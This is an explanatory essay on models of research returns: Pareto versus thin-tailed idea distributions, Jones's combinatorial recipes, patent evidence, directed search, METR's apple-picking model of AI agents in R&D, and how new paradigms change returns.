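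### Recipes and ingredients

Jones grants that the world may work as Kortum describes, but he is uncomfortable with having to assume the Pareto tail. In other areas, economists usually derive such tails. City sizes, firm sizes, incomes and wealth all follow Pareto distributions, and existing models explain each of them as a result of exponential growth. Kortum instead assumes the Pareto tail and uses it to explain exponential growth.

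He also complains that the model ignores how new ideas combine old ones. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Paul Romer observed that the chemicals in a children's chemistry set can form more distinct mixtures than there are atoms in the universe. Martin Weitzman built a growth model around such combinations in 1998. But in his model the number of combinations grew so fast that it stopped limiting growth, which depended instead on how many combinations people could process.

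An idea in Jones's model is a recipe. Each of N ingredients is either in a recipe or left out, so ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make about a million. The quality of each recipe is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and the economy uses the best recipe. N counts only ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated, so adding an ingredient means learning the quality of every new recipe it makes possible. This doubles K, the number of recipes evaluated.

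Suppose quality is exponentially distributed, so that the typical frontier after K draws is ln K. If N ingredients give K = 2^N recipes, the frontier is N × ln 2, or about 0.69N. When the number of ingredients grows at 2 per cent a year, the frontier therefore also grows at 2 per cent a year, indefinitely. The thin tail makes better recipes exponentially scarcer, but the number of draws rises fast enough to compensate. If K instead grew at a steady percentage rate, the frontier would rise by a constant amount each year, and its percentage growth would fall toward zero.

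### Which thin tails work

The argument extends to some other thin tails. Jones proves that steady growth of N leads to steady growth of the frontier if and only if the local tail elasticity, η, eventually rises as a power of quality, x^α, with α above zero. The frontier then grows at the growth rate of N divided by α.

This follows from the rule for the typical frontier, T(A) = 1/K. With K = 2^N, the rule becomes −ln T(A) = N × ln 2. If η rises as x^α, −ln T(x) does too, so A^α is proportional to N. The table shows the result for five of the distributions in their standard forms, where g is the growth rate of N.

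| Search distribution | η at quality x | Typical frontier with N ingredients | Growth of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | θ | 2^(N/θ) | accelerates explosively |
| Lognormal | about ln x | about e^(1.18√N) | accelerates |
| Exponential | x | 0.69N | steady at g |
| Normal | about x² | about 1.18√N | steady at g/2 |
| Gompertz | x × e^x | about ln(0.69N) | fades to zero |

The lognormal tail is thin enough to make r fall to zero, but too heavy for steady growth when the number of draws grows combinatorially. Jones finds this somewhat surprising. He calculates that steady growth from a lognormal would need ln K to rise with the square of time, which means K would grow faster than exponentially but slower than combinatorially. Acemoglu and Azar, whose work inspired Jones's model, had assumed 2^N recipes and a Pareto tail. They got steady growth because they added only one new ingredient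 per period, so N grew linearly.

So the combinatorial model also depends on the shape of the tail. Its advantage is that it needs only familiar distributions, such as the normal, exponential, logistic and gamma. The unit used to measure quality still matters, because switching from the logarithm of productivity to productivity itself can turn steady growth into explosive growth.

### Returns per recipe and returns per ingredient

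Even with combinations, r still falls as ingredients are added, because each recipe is a draw. For an exponential tail, r is 0.14 with ten ingredients, 0.07 with twenty and 0.014 with a hundred. But adding one ingredient to a hundred raises N by one per cent and doubles the number of recipes. With an exponential tail, every one per cent rise in N raises the frontier by one per cent. With a normal tail, the gain is half a per cent. In general, the gain is 1/α per cent at any N, so returns per ingredient are constant in this sense.

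For a growth forecast, the important question is what a year of research effort buys. Jones uses the standard research equation for ingredients instead of for technology. The number of new ingredients per year is proportional to R^λ × N^φ, where a positive φ means that known ingredients make new ones easier to add and a negative φ means that they make it harder. In the simplest case, λ = 1 and φ = 0, each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year. N is proportional to A^α, so

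growth rate of A is proportional to R × A^(−α)

A Pareto tail with θ = α gives the same equation when each researcher makes a fixed number of draws. An economist with data only on research staff and productivity would therefore estimate the same constant returns in both cases, even though one tail is heavy and the other is thin.

The model also allows constant returns above one without an infinite mean. A Weibull tail with a shape parameter of 0.8 has a mean of about 1.13, and its returns per ingredient are 1.25. That would be enough for acceleration in a loop where AI systems do the research, if effort adds ingredients rather than individual recipes.

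### What the patent record shows

The flow of patents rises exponentially in Jones's model but stays constant in Kortum's. In both, the number of records per good equals the growth rate of K. In Jones's model, each new ingredient doubles K and so yields about 0.69 records per good on average, and a growing number of researchers adds more and more ingredients. Each record is a smaller percentage step than the last, so constant growth requires more and more of them. With Kortum's Pareto tail, the steps stay the same size, so a constant flow of records is enough.

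American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which is consistent with a constant flow. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that if the Pareto version of Kortum's model were right, the rise in patents would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, but no such increase occurred.

Part of the disagreement is about which patents to count. Kortum left out patents by foreign inventors because his model describes an economy that makes all its own discoveries, and he noted that the total including them would have shown a clear upward trend. Jones replies that a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. That makes the total the right series for a country that imports technology, and on that point his case seems stronger.

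Legal reforms since about 1980 may also have changed what counts as a patent, so Jones looks for measures that they should affect less:

- Kelly and colleagues used machine learning on the text of patents to identify breakthroughs, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their number rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and more than twentyfold over the whole century. Between 1950 and 2002 it grew by 3.9 per cent a year, or 2.0 per cent without computers and electronics.
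- Of 129 technology classes, only eight had falling patent numbers between 1950 and 1990, mostly in declining industries such as leather and railways. The weighted average growth rate was 3.6 per cent a year.
- Academic publications have grown by 3.3 to 4.4 per cent a year since 1970, depending on the database, and their annual number has risen between fivefold and ninefold.

The breakthrough series is the most useful of these, but it does not rise smoothly. It collapsed during the Second World War, stayed roughly level from 1950 to 1980 and then grew about eightfold by 2002. Economic growth did not follow this path, and Jones suggests that long, variable delays and measurement problems may explain why. Publications are weaker evidence because a paper does not have to beat the frontier. If a publication is closer to a draw than to a record, both models predict that publications will multiply.

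Jones cautiously concludes that the evidence favours combinations and thin tails, but calls for better measures of ideas. The rise in patents since 1985 is hard to reconcile with a constant flow, but so are the seventy flat years before it with the simplest combinatorial model, in which patents per researcher are constant. That model can reproduce the fall in patents per researcher that Kortum documented only if λ is below one or φ is negative. More recent work by Fort and colleagues, cited in Teng's *Innovation through Recombination* (2025), finds instead that researchers have become more productive at patenting, while the growth in output that accompanies a given amount of patenting has declined, as it would if steps were shrinking.

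Thin tails also make profit margins and productivity differences harder to explain. With an exponential tail, the expected gap between the best idea and the second best stays the same in absolute terms, so it shrinks as a percentage of a rising frontier. Percentage differences in productivity between goods would therefore disappear over time. A firm whose only advantage is that its idea is better than the second best would lose its profit margin too, and with it the incentive to do research. With a Pareto tail, the percentage gaps persist. Jones treats the problem with thin tails as a reason to look for another explanation of margins and productivity differences, but it could equally count as evidence for the heavier tail.

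### Evidence on recombination in drug research

Patent counts test the combinatorial model only indirectly. Jones cites more direct evidence from Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents that combine existing technologies in a new way rose from half in the nineteenth century to more than three quarters in recent decades.

Teng measured recombination in anti-allergic drugs, whose ingredients are easy to identify. Chemists can break a small molecule into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give it its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent combined functional groups that earlier drugs had used, and 13 per cent introduced a new group. The share with new groups fell over time. In a growth model fitted to these data, removing recombination cuts growth by 80 per cent at first and eventually reduces it to zero.

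This is good evidence that recombination matters in one field with an unusually clear set of ingredients. It does not measure the tail of drug quality, so we cannot use it to distinguish a thin-tailed search from a Pareto one. It also suggests that chemists knew many functional groups long before they had tried all their combinations. If so, the number of known ingredients would be a poor guide to Jones's N, and progress could continue for a long time through untested combinations.

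### Who evaluates the recipes?

Testing is the hardest problem for the combinatorial model because each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. The eleventh ingredient adds 1,024 recipes, and the thirty-first adds more than a billion. If every recipe needs a separate test, a team must double its cumulative number of tests to add one ingredient. Steady percentage growth in testing then adds ingredients at a constant rate, and with an exponential tail the frontier's growth rate fades just as it does without combinations. The automated research systems that Yang and Cao studied are close to this case, since each candidate program needs its own evaluation.

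Jones has several answers. He first notes that the flow of new ideas in the patent record has grown as the model predicts, though a rising number of successes does not show that researchers examined all the alternatives. He also argues that only the good recipes take time to evaluate. When Romer presented his calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations weren't like "chicken ice cream". A cook can dismiss that quickly. Chess grandmasters likewise find strong moves without working through every line of play. In the simplest version of the model, each researcher discovers a constant number of record-breaking ideas per year, which seems manageable. Finally, research teams have grown, and patents combine more technologies than they used to. If larger teams are necessary to judge more complicated recipes, φ is negative and growth is slower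 but does not stop.

The comparison with cooks and chess players is hard to reconcile with the model's assumption that the quality of each recipe is independent of all the others. A cook rejects chicken ice cream without making it because experience with similar dishes is informative. In the model, such experience would not help anyone guess which recipes to skip. With a hundred ingredients, every recipe has a hundred others that differ from it by a single ingredient, and one would expect their qualities to be similar. Jones leaves such correlation to later work, but he expects his results to hold if it falls off quickly.

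## When ideas build on one another and search has a direction

In the models of Kortum and Jones, the economy uses only the best idea for each product, and a failed idea gives no hint about where to look next. Both assumptions fit AI research poorly. Researchers can combine many improvements in the same training run, such as a better rule for adjusting the network, cleaner data and faster code for the chips. They also choose what to try next based on what worked before.

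*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a small example in which an AI agent, a system that carries out a task on its own, tried about 700 changes to a program that trains a small language model. About 20 of the changes helped, and together they cut training time by about 11 per cent. In the simple model, only the best of the 700 would have counted.

### Improvements that multiply

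Suppose a training system has n components and its overall efficiency is the product of theirs, so that doubling the efficiency of two components makes the system four times as efficient. Each component has its own pool of ideas, with a Pareto tail of index θ. If the team spreads its draws evenly, each component gets K/n of them and typically reaches an efficiency of (K/n)^(1/θ). Multiplying the n components together gives

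A = (K/n)^(n/θ)

Dividing K by n changes A only by a constant factor, so

r = n/θ

With five components and θ = 4, one per cent more draws raises each component's efficiency by a quarter of a per cent and the whole system's by 1.25 per cent. The average draw from such a pool is only a third better than the worst possible one, so r can exceed one without an infinite mean. After 5,000 draws split evenly among the components, each component is typically 5.6 times as efficient as at the start, and the system is about 5,600 times as efficient. Using all 5,000 draws on one component would have made the system only 8.4 times as efficient.

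Kortum's economy also contains many separate searches, but A there is the geometric mean across goods, which undoes the multiplication and leaves r at 1/θ.

If the components have different tails, r is the sum of their values of 1/θ. Three components with θ values of 2, 4 and 4 give r = 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. r has this value for any fixed division of effort. The best division gives each component a share of the draws proportional to its 1/θ, which here is half for the first component and a quarter for each of the others.

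Accumulation raises r, but r still falls as the number of draws grows. If the five pools have exponential tails, r halves from 0.72 after 5,000 draws to 0.36 after five million, just as it does for a single component over a thousandfold increase.

An estimate of r from past growth cannot separate n from θ either. A value of 1.25 could come from five components with θ = 4 or from ten with θ = 8. The difference matters if some components have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code, which already runs at half its maximum efficiency and so can only double it. If one of the five components reaches such a limit, r drops from 1.25 to 1, and progress slows from faster than exponential to exponential.

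### When costs add

Efficiency gains multiply when, for example, one improvement reduces the number of training steps and another reduces the time per step. Within each step, however, parts of the calculation often run one after another, so their times add. Doubling the speed of a part that takes half of the step's time shortens the step by only a quarter.

For two such components, Cunningham and colleagues write

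1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where 1/A₁ and 1/A₂ are the costs of the two components. A one per cent improvement in one component now raises A only by that component's share of the total cost. So r is an average of the separate values of 1/θ, weighted by cost, instead of their sum. If θ is 4 everywhere, r is 0.25, whether the system has five components or five hundred.

When the tails differ, r changes over time even though each component has constant returns. Suppose two components start with equal costs and receive equal numbers of draws, but one has θ = 1 and the other has θ = 4. At first, r is 0.625. It falls to 0.36 after a tenfold increase in draws and to 0.27 after a hundredfold increase, because the component with θ = 4 improves more slowly and now accounts for 97 per cent of the cost. Moving draws to that component would help, but r would still approach 0.25.

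The effect is stronger if AI systems can improve only some of the components. If AI research improves one of two components that use equal resources and leaves the other unchanged, the whole system can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a limited gain a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new network architectures.

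A real training system mixes the two cases. If θ is 4 in every pool, r exceeds one only if at least five factors multiply. Counting a system's parts is therefore a poor way to estimate n, because the costs of many parts may only add together.

### Searching among similar ideas

The assumption that options are independent is harder to relax, because the searcher's choices then matter. Callander (2011), in *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error*, placed the options on a line and modelled their outcomes as a Brownian motion, the jagged path made by adding up many small random steps. Neighbouring options therefore have similar outcomes. He applied the model to the development of new products.

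*Searching for Good Policies* (Callander 2008), an earlier paper about government policy, describes what a searcher can infer on such a path. Beyond the last option tried, the variance of the outcome grows in proportion to the distance from it. Between two options already tried, the expected outcome lies on the straight line connecting their outcomes. The variance there is greatest halfway between the two options, where it is a quarter of the variance from moving the full distance between them into unexplored territory.

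These rules imply that returns depend on the direction of the search. A team might keep moving outwards along a path with no overall trend, where each step changes quality by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one. The best quality so far then averages about 7 units above the start after 100 steps and about 79 after 10,000. This gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so r is about one half when the team measures quality from its starting point. Independent draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would typically reach only 2.3 after 100 draws and 3.7 after 10,000. The team can also expect more than a hundred records in 10,000 steps, compared with fewer than ten in the same number of independent draws.

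On a Brownian path, each idea's value includes everything the team gained or lost on the way to it, so the correlation between ideas persists, unlike the mild correlation that Pruszczyk and Schehr describe, which fades after a few draws.

Now suppose the team stays between two options it has already tried and keeps testing the midpoints of the remaining gaps. Each round halves the gaps, which halves the variance at the next midpoints. The best option found falls short of the best one in the interval by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of K. When search goes in this direction, r falls towards zero, as it does in a pool with a ceiling.

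Searchers in these models usually begin by moving beyond the options already tried and end by searching between them. In Callander's 2008 paper, voters want an outcome close to a target. They first make large changes in one direction, then smaller ones between policies they have tried, and finally settle on one policy. Callander proves that policy can get stuck at any outcome, however far from the target. His voters care only about the current period, so they give no weight to what an experiment would teach later voters.

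*The Dynamics of Innovation* (Garfagnini and Strulovici, 2010) models successive generations of innovators, who similarly stop making radical innovations after a finite time, even if the path slopes upwards on average, and then fine-tune towards a local optimum. An economist who estimated r during the early, radical phase would overestimate the returns to the fine-tuning that follows.

*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) applies the same kind of path to science, with questions along the line and answers as the height of the path. In one of its examples, proteins with similar chemical sequences tend to have similar structures, so finding one protein's structure helps biologists predict the structures of similar proteins. Carnehl and Schneider measure the value of an answer by how much it improves decisions about all the questions near it. Decision-makers act on a guess only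 if its variance is below a tolerance q.

Under this measure, an answer just beyond existing knowledge is worth little, because people could already guess it fairly well. The value peaks at 1.5q when the question is 3q away from existing knowledge, then falls towards q, the value of an isolated answer that doesn't help people guess the answers in between. Filling a gap in existing knowledge can be worth more than moving outwards, since an answer in the middle of a gap of length 6q is worth about 1.85q.

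Researchers who want the greatest immediate benefit therefore never go further than 3q beyond the frontier. Carnehl and Schneider show that society may still gain from discoveries beyond that distance, which they call moonshots. A moonshot leaves a gap in which later researchers can work more productively. It is worthwhile if the funder is patient and the cost of research is neither very low nor very high. This spillover is local, whereas the one in Kortum's model improves every later draw. Two fields with the same number of discoveries can therefore offer the next researcher different returns, depending on where the discoveries lie.

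### From smooth landscapes to random ones

Most research problems have far more than one dimension. In the late 1980s, the biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed the NK model, which generates artificial landscapes for problems with many interacting choices. A design consists of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes a random amount to the design's quality, and that amount depends on the choice's own setting and the settings of K other choices. This K is unrelated to cumulative research.

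If the choices do not interact, the landscape is smooth and has a single peak. Sixteen choices with two options each give 65,536 possible designs, but a team can find the best one with 16 comparisons by testing each choice separately. Interactions create more peaks, and a step-by-step search can get stuck on one that is not the highest. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) describes a landscape with 296 peaks, in which each of 16 choices interacts with five others.

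At the other extreme, every choice interacts with every other, so changing one setting redraws all the contributions, and neighbouring designs are no more alike in quality than distant ones. Each design has a 1/17 chance of being better than all 16 of its neighbours, so such a landscape has about 3,900 peaks on average. The only way to be certain of finding the best design is to test all 65,536. The simple search model and Jones's recipes both have this kind of landscape.

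Landscapes with the same number of choices and interactions can have very different numbers of peaks. *The surprising little effectiveness of cooperative algorithms in parallel problem solving* (2019) points out that the success of a local search therefore depends on the particular landscape. Knowing how strongly the parts of a system interact would not be enough to calculate r.

### The apple-picking model

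Cunningham and Shetty of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, built a simpler model of humans and AI agents searching together. The model treats possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree, and every apple picked counts towards progress. Humans can reach all the apples, but agents can reach only those below a certain height. An apple counts as low if an agent can find it, however valuable it is.

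In the model, a unit of effort removes a constant percentage of the apples that are within reach and still on the tree. Let s be the share of all apples that an agent can reach. Let h be human effort and a agent effort, each multiplied by the rate at which it finds apples. Then

apples remaining = s × e^(−h−a) + (1 − s) × e^(−h)

The first term is the share of low apples left and the second is the share of high ones. Human effort reduces both, while agent effort reduces only the first.

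For illustration, suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as humans do. Let one unit of spending be the amount that makes h = 1 if it all goes to humans, or a = 5 if it all goes to agents.

| Spending | Apples left with agents only | Apples left with humans only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 44.9% | 60.7% |
| 1 unit | 40.4% | 36.8% |
| 2 units | 40.0% | 13.5% |

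The agents are ahead until about 0.9 units of spending, when the humans overtake them. The agents' second unit achieves almost nothing. This is why Cunningham and Shetty argue that an agent that does a week's worth of human work cannot do two weeks' worth by running twice. Their loose estimates of what agents could add to well-optimised algorithms in March 2026 are about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

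The agents contribute more in total if humans have not picked first. They can pick 60 per cent of the apples on an untouched tree, but after one unit of human effort, only 22 per cent of the original apples are both low and still there. Where humans have picked first, however, the agents leave 15 per cent of the original apples on the tree instead of 40 per cent, because the humans have already picked many of the high ones.

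The cheapest plan is to spend on agents until another dollar would pick as many apples if spent on humans, and then to switch to humans. In the example, the switch comes after 0.36 units of spending, when half the apples are gone. Humans alone would have needed 0.69 units to pick that many, so the agents save about a third of a unit. The saving doesn't grow after the switch, because each dollar of human effort then removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have without the agents.

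Many forecasts instead assume that AI multiplies the productivity of human researchers or replaces them with cheaper equivalents. Either effect would make progress permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, a new generation of agents causes another jump in progress only if it can reach higher apples. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smoother in practice, partly because companies release new models so often.

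### Why the level of technology is not enough

Suppose two trees, each representing an algorithm, have half their apples left. Agents picked from the first, leaving 10 per cent of the original apples low down and 40 per cent high up. Humans picked from the second, leaving 30 per cent low down and 20 per cent high up. Both algorithms have made the same progress, but agents can reach only the low apples, so they could still pick 30 per cent of the original apples from the second tree and only 10 per cent from the first.

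The level of technology, A, therefore does not fully describe the state of the search. Cunningham and Shetty note that A would be enough only on a degenerate landscape, such as the random ones in Kortum's model. In that model, the chance that a new draw beats the frontier is T(A), regardless of which ideas have been tried or who tried them. If spillovers improve later draws, the chance also depends on K. On any other landscape, the next gain depends on which improvements the team has made and which it can still reach.

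The apple model also fits the standard research equation. With humans alone, the share of apples remaining is e^(−h), so the natural logarithm of one over that share is h. Cunningham and Shetty set A equal to this logarithm to the power 1/β, which gives human research a constant r of 1/β. Under the same formula, if β = 1 and agents start on the untouched tree in the example, their r is close to 1 at first, about 0.5 at the point where spending should switch to humans, and 0.06 after a full unit of spending. However much agents search, they never raise A above the level that 0.92 units of human spending would reach.

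An r estimated from human research therefore describes searchers who could reach the whole tree, and it applies to agents only if they can too. If they can, s is 1, agents are additional researchers, and the standard equation works. So the dispute is about how quickly s rises and how many valuable improvements lie above s. Past growth rates provide little evidence about either if humans did nearly all the past research.

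### When agents help to build better agents

In a second version of the model, the apples make the agents taller. Each generation of agents picks every apple within its reach, and the reach of the next generation is a constant c times the number of apples picked so far, after subtracting the minimum needed to build a useful agent. Let f be the density of apples at the height that agents have just reached. A small increase in reach then exposes f times as many new apples, which raises the next generation's reach by c × f times the original increase. According to Cunningham and Shetty, progress without further human effort is self-sustaining if

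c × f > 1

This condition is exact only if humans have picked none of the apples above the agents' reach. If humans have picked a share p of those apples, each new stretch of the tree has fewer left, and the model's condition becomes c × (1 − p) × f > 1. Human progress can therefore weaken the loop it helped to start. With c × f = 1.5, for instance, the loop fails once humans have picked a third or more of the higher apples.

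The condition is also local, so it can hold at one height and fail at the next. A dense stretch of apples can start a series of growing jumps that dies out where the tree becomes sparse.

Cunningham and Shetty also express the condition in terms of time horizons. Growth is explosive if each doubling of the agents' time horizon improves research enough to more than double it in the next generation. The two tests can disagree. If reach goes from 0.10 to 0.20 and then to 0.35, the second increase is larger than the first, but only the first is a doubling. As with r, the answer depends on the unit of measurement.

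Cunningham and Shetty describe the self-improvement version as a proof of concept. Their main evidence for limited reach is that agents' improvements tend to be shallow, including in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster. Cunningham and colleagues later listed this pattern among the best evidence against acceleration. Cunningham is the lead author of both works, so the later one is not an independent endorsement.

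Several of the model's stated limits could change its forecasts. It counts only the work that agents do alone and leaves out their help to human researchers, which would speed up human progress too. It also leaves out the scarcity of computing power for experiments, which would slow both humans and agents. In the model, finding one apple does not help anyone find another, but researchers on a landscape of similar ideas would use each success to decide where to look next. Cunningham and Shetty are unsure whether such directed search would change their conclusions much. They suspect that agents are good at climbing nearby hills and worse at finding distant ones, a difference the model represents as low and high apples.

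The model also assumes that human discoveries create no new opportunities for agents. A new training method, for example, comes with dozens of settings that nobody has tuned yet, and agents already tune settings well. If deep discoveries regularly make new easy improvements available, the agents' returns recover after each discovery, and their average returns over time depend on how often such discoveries occur.

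## What a new paradigm can do to the distribution

If deep discoveries keep making new easy improvements available, the returns to research depend on more than the ideas within reach today. A *paradigm* is a shared approach that determines which pool of ideas researchers draw from. Sugarcane breeders changed paradigms when they began choosing which plants to cross instead of crossing them at random. Progress often speeds up after such a change, but how long the faster progress lasts depends on how the change affected the search.

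### Four kinds of breakthrough

In the simplest case, a new paradigm multiplies the value of every idea by the same factor. For example, a new fertiliser might double the yield of every crop variety, including those breeders have already tested. The frontier then doubles at once, and r stays the same, whatever the shape of the tail.

A new paradigm often improves only the draws made after it. Suppose a team has made a million draws from a Pareto distribution with θ = 2, so the typical frontier is 1,000. A new paradigm then makes every later draw twice as good. The chance of exceeding any high level becomes four times as large, so each new draw is worth four old ones. After another million draws, the frontier is 58 per cent higher than it would have been without the new paradigm. After nine million, it is 92 per cent higher, and it eventually approaches double. Measured r jumps from 0.5 to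 2 when the paradigm arrives, then falls to 0.8 after a million more draws and 0.54 after nine million. So r can exceed one for a while even though the long-run returns to research have not changed.

A breakthrough can also make ideas cheaper to try without making them better. The same budget then buys more draws, but a given number of draws still leads to the same frontier. If draws become four times cheaper, an economist who measures research in money finds the same burst as in the Pareto example, while one who counts draws finds no change in r. An economist with data only on spending and the frontier could not distinguish the two breakthroughs. Cheaper draws are worth much less if the tail is thin. With an exponential tail and a frontier of 13.8 after a million draws, making draws four times cheaper eventually adds only ln 4, or about 1.4 units, to the frontier.

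A lasting change in r requires a change in the tail. If θ falls from 4 to 2, r rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and stays there. After a million draws with θ = 4, the typical frontier is about 32. One draw in a thousand from the new distribution exceeds that, and a million new draws raise the frontier to about 1,000. Another million draws from the old distribution would have raised it only to 38.

*Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of a tail index that changes over time. In Chen's model, each firm improves by copying a randomly chosen, more productive firm. If productivity starts with a Pareto distribution, it keeps one, but the tail index θ falls towards one. Average productivity is proportional to θ/(θ − 1), so a fall in the index from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the average by 83 per cent. Chen finds that the tail index of firm sizes fell as incomes rose in 33 mostly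 rich countries between 2008 and 2017, and that it has fallen steadily in the United States for four decades. Because these firms are copying techniques already in use, the data provide little evidence about the tail of undiscovered ideas.

The remaining possibility is that researchers move to a new pool whose tail is also thin. In this case r jumps and then falls again.

### A fresh pool with twice the scale

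Suppose a team has made 1,000,000 draws from an exponential pool with an average quality of 1. The typical frontier is 13.8, and r is 0.072. The team then discovers another exponential pool with an average quality of 2. After n draws from the new pool, the best idea found there typically has a quality of 2 ln n.

The new pool looks worse at first. After 100 draws, its best idea typically reaches 9.2, a third below the frontier. It catches up after 1,000 draws, when 2 ln n equals ln 1,000,000. In general, a pool with b times the scale catches up after 1,000,000^(1/b) draws. That is about 32 draws if the scale is four times as large, but about 285,000 if it is only 10 per cent larger.

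Once the new pool overtakes the old one, r depends on which past research the economist counts. If the economist counts only the 1,000 draws from the new pool, r is 1/ln 1,000, or 0.145. Measured against all 1,001,000 draws the team has made, r is about 145, because one more draw adds the same amount to the frontier but increases the number of draws by a percentage about a thousand times smaller.

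| Draws from the new pool | Typical frontier | r, counting only draws from the new pool | r, counting all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 0.145 | 145 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 0.109 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 23.0 | 0.087 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 0.072 | 0.145 |
| 10,000,000 | 32.2 | 0.062 | 0.068 |

Both measures of r describe the same progress. Between the 1,000th and the 2,000th draw from the new pool, the frontier rises by 10 per cent. The number of draws from the new pool doubles, while total research rises by only 0.1 per cent.

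The choice of which draws to count matters once a forecaster treats r as a constant. Suppose the team makes another million draws after the new pool overtakes the old one, which doubles its total research. If the forecaster counts all draws, a constant r of 145 predicts that the frontier will rise by a factor of 2^145, a number with 44 digits. If the forecaster counts only draws from the new pool, the count rises about a thousandfold, and a constant r of 0.145 predicts a factor of 2.7. The frontier actually doubles. The second forecast is much closer but still too high, because r is falling.

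Leaving out too much past research causes the opposite error. If an economist starts counting after the new pool has already had 10,000 draws, measured r at the 20,000th draw is about 0.05, half the value a full count would give.

When all research is counted, r stays above one until the new pool has had about 96,000 draws. Even so, progress would not speed up during that time if AI systems did the research and the number of draws per year were proportional to A. Each draw adds 2/n units to the frontier, so with c × A draws a year, the frontier's growth rate is 2c/n, which falls as n rises. The rule that progress accelerates when r exceeds one assumes that r stays constant, and here r falls too fast for the rule to apply.

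The unit of quality also affects how we classify the breakthrough. If ln x is exponential with a scale of 1/4, x is Pareto with θ = 4. Doubling the scale of ln x to 1/2 lowers θ to 2. A team that measures quality by ln x would say it had found a new thin-tailed pool and the rise in r was temporary, while a team that measures x would say the tail index had fallen and the rise was permanent.

### How returns can fall in every pool but not in the long run

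Now suppose the team moves to a pool with twice the scale each time its total number of draws grows tenfold. Its 900,000 draws from the first pool bring the total to a million and the frontier to 13.7. The frontier is 32 at ten million total draws, 73 at a hundred million, and 165 at a billion.

Each tenfold increase in research multiplies the frontier by about 2.3, which corresponds to an average r of about 0.36. This average falls only slowly, towards 0.30. Returns fall much faster within each pool. Counting only the research done in the third pool, r is 0.125 when that pool overtakes the second and 0.055 when the team leaves it. An economist would therefore find nearly constant returns by measuring the frontier once per paradigm, but steeply diminishing returns by studying a single paradigm.

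Near-constant returns in this example depend on when the team finds new pools, because the tail within each pool is thin. If the team found a pool with twice the scale of the last after every million draws, the frontier would grow exponentially with K, and r would rise without limit. If each new pool required a larger multiple of past research than the last, r would fall.

Evenson and Kislev describe a similar succession of technologies at the end of their 1976 paper. Basic researchers keep discovering new technologies, all with the same exponential distribution, and applied researchers search each one until it is exhausted. In the long run, applied researchers exhaust technologies as fast as basic researchers discover them. The faster new technologies arrive, the less search each receives before it is exhausted, because the technologies compete for researchers.

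In this model, each new technology adds its own income, so it does not have to be better than an old one. Evenson and Kislev give electricity and antibiotics as examples. If the same number of technologies arrives each year and researchers develop each one to about the same level, total income rises by a roughly constant amount per year, so its percentage growth rate falls. To keep percentage growth steady, basic research would have to discover more or better technologies each year.

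### When paradigms themselves vary in quality

The right schedule can also arise by chance. Suppose each paradigm has a random scale S, and the quality of an idea is S times an exponential variable Y with mean 1. If the scales follow a Pareto distribution with θ = 2, most paradigms are poor and a few are extremely good.

An idea with a given value of Y exceeds x if its paradigm has a scale above x/Y. The probability of that is (x/Y)^(−2), which equals Y² × x^(−2) as long as x is larger than Y. Averaging over all ideas replaces Y² by its mean, which is 2 for the exponential distribution. At high x, then,

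T(x) is about 2 × x^(−2)

The combined tail is Pareto with the same index as the distribution of paradigms, even though the tail within each paradigm is thin. At x = 10, the Pareto approximation is already accurate to within 1 per cent.

The statistician Leo Breiman proved the general result, known as Breiman's lemma, in 1965. *Inverse Problems under Sarmanov dependence structure* (2016) states it for the product of two independent variables. The first has a power-law tail with index θ, possibly multiplied by a slowly changing factor, and the second has a finite average when raised to some power above θ. The tail of the product is then approximately the tail of the first variable times the average of the second variable's θ-th power. An exponential variable meets the condition on the second variable for every θ. Independence here means that ideas vary by the same proportion in good paradigms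 as in poor ones.

A paradigm's contribution to quality can also add to an idea's instead of multiplying it. *Regularly Varying Functions* (Jessen and Mikosch, 2006) shows that adding a variable with a much thinner tail to one with a power-law tail leaves the tail index unchanged. So if a paradigm sets a base level of quality with a power-law tail, and each idea adds a thin-tailed amount to it, the total has the same tail index as the base level.

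For r to stay constant, research has to keep sampling new paradigms. If the team makes 1,000 draws in each paradigm before trying another, a million draws cover 1,000 paradigms and ten million cover 10,000. The best idea in each paradigm equals the paradigm's scale times a thin-tailed number, so Breiman's lemma applies to these best ideas too, and the long-run r is 1/θ, or 0.5. If the number of paradigms grows only with the square root of K, r falls towards 0.25. If the team stops looking for new paradigms, r falls towards zero, as in any exponential pool.

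The team can divide its effort unevenly. For example, it could always spend a tenth of its draws on new paradigms and use the rest to refine ideas in the best one found so far. The best scale would still grow in proportion to K^(1/θ), as long as the share of research spent on new paradigms does not shrink towards zero.

This argument explains how a Pareto tail could arise from thin-tailed pools, but it assumes that the paradigms' scales are already Pareto. *Asymptotic tail behavior of phase-type scale mixture distributions* (Rojas-Nandayapa and Xie, 2015) studies when products of this type have heavy tails, for a class of variables that includes the exponential. If the scales are also exponential, the combined tail falls roughly as e^(−2√x), which is faster than any power law. After a million draws r is about 0.13, almost twice its value in a single exponential pool, but it still falls towards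 zero. If there is a best possible paradigm, the combined tail must eventually become thin as well.

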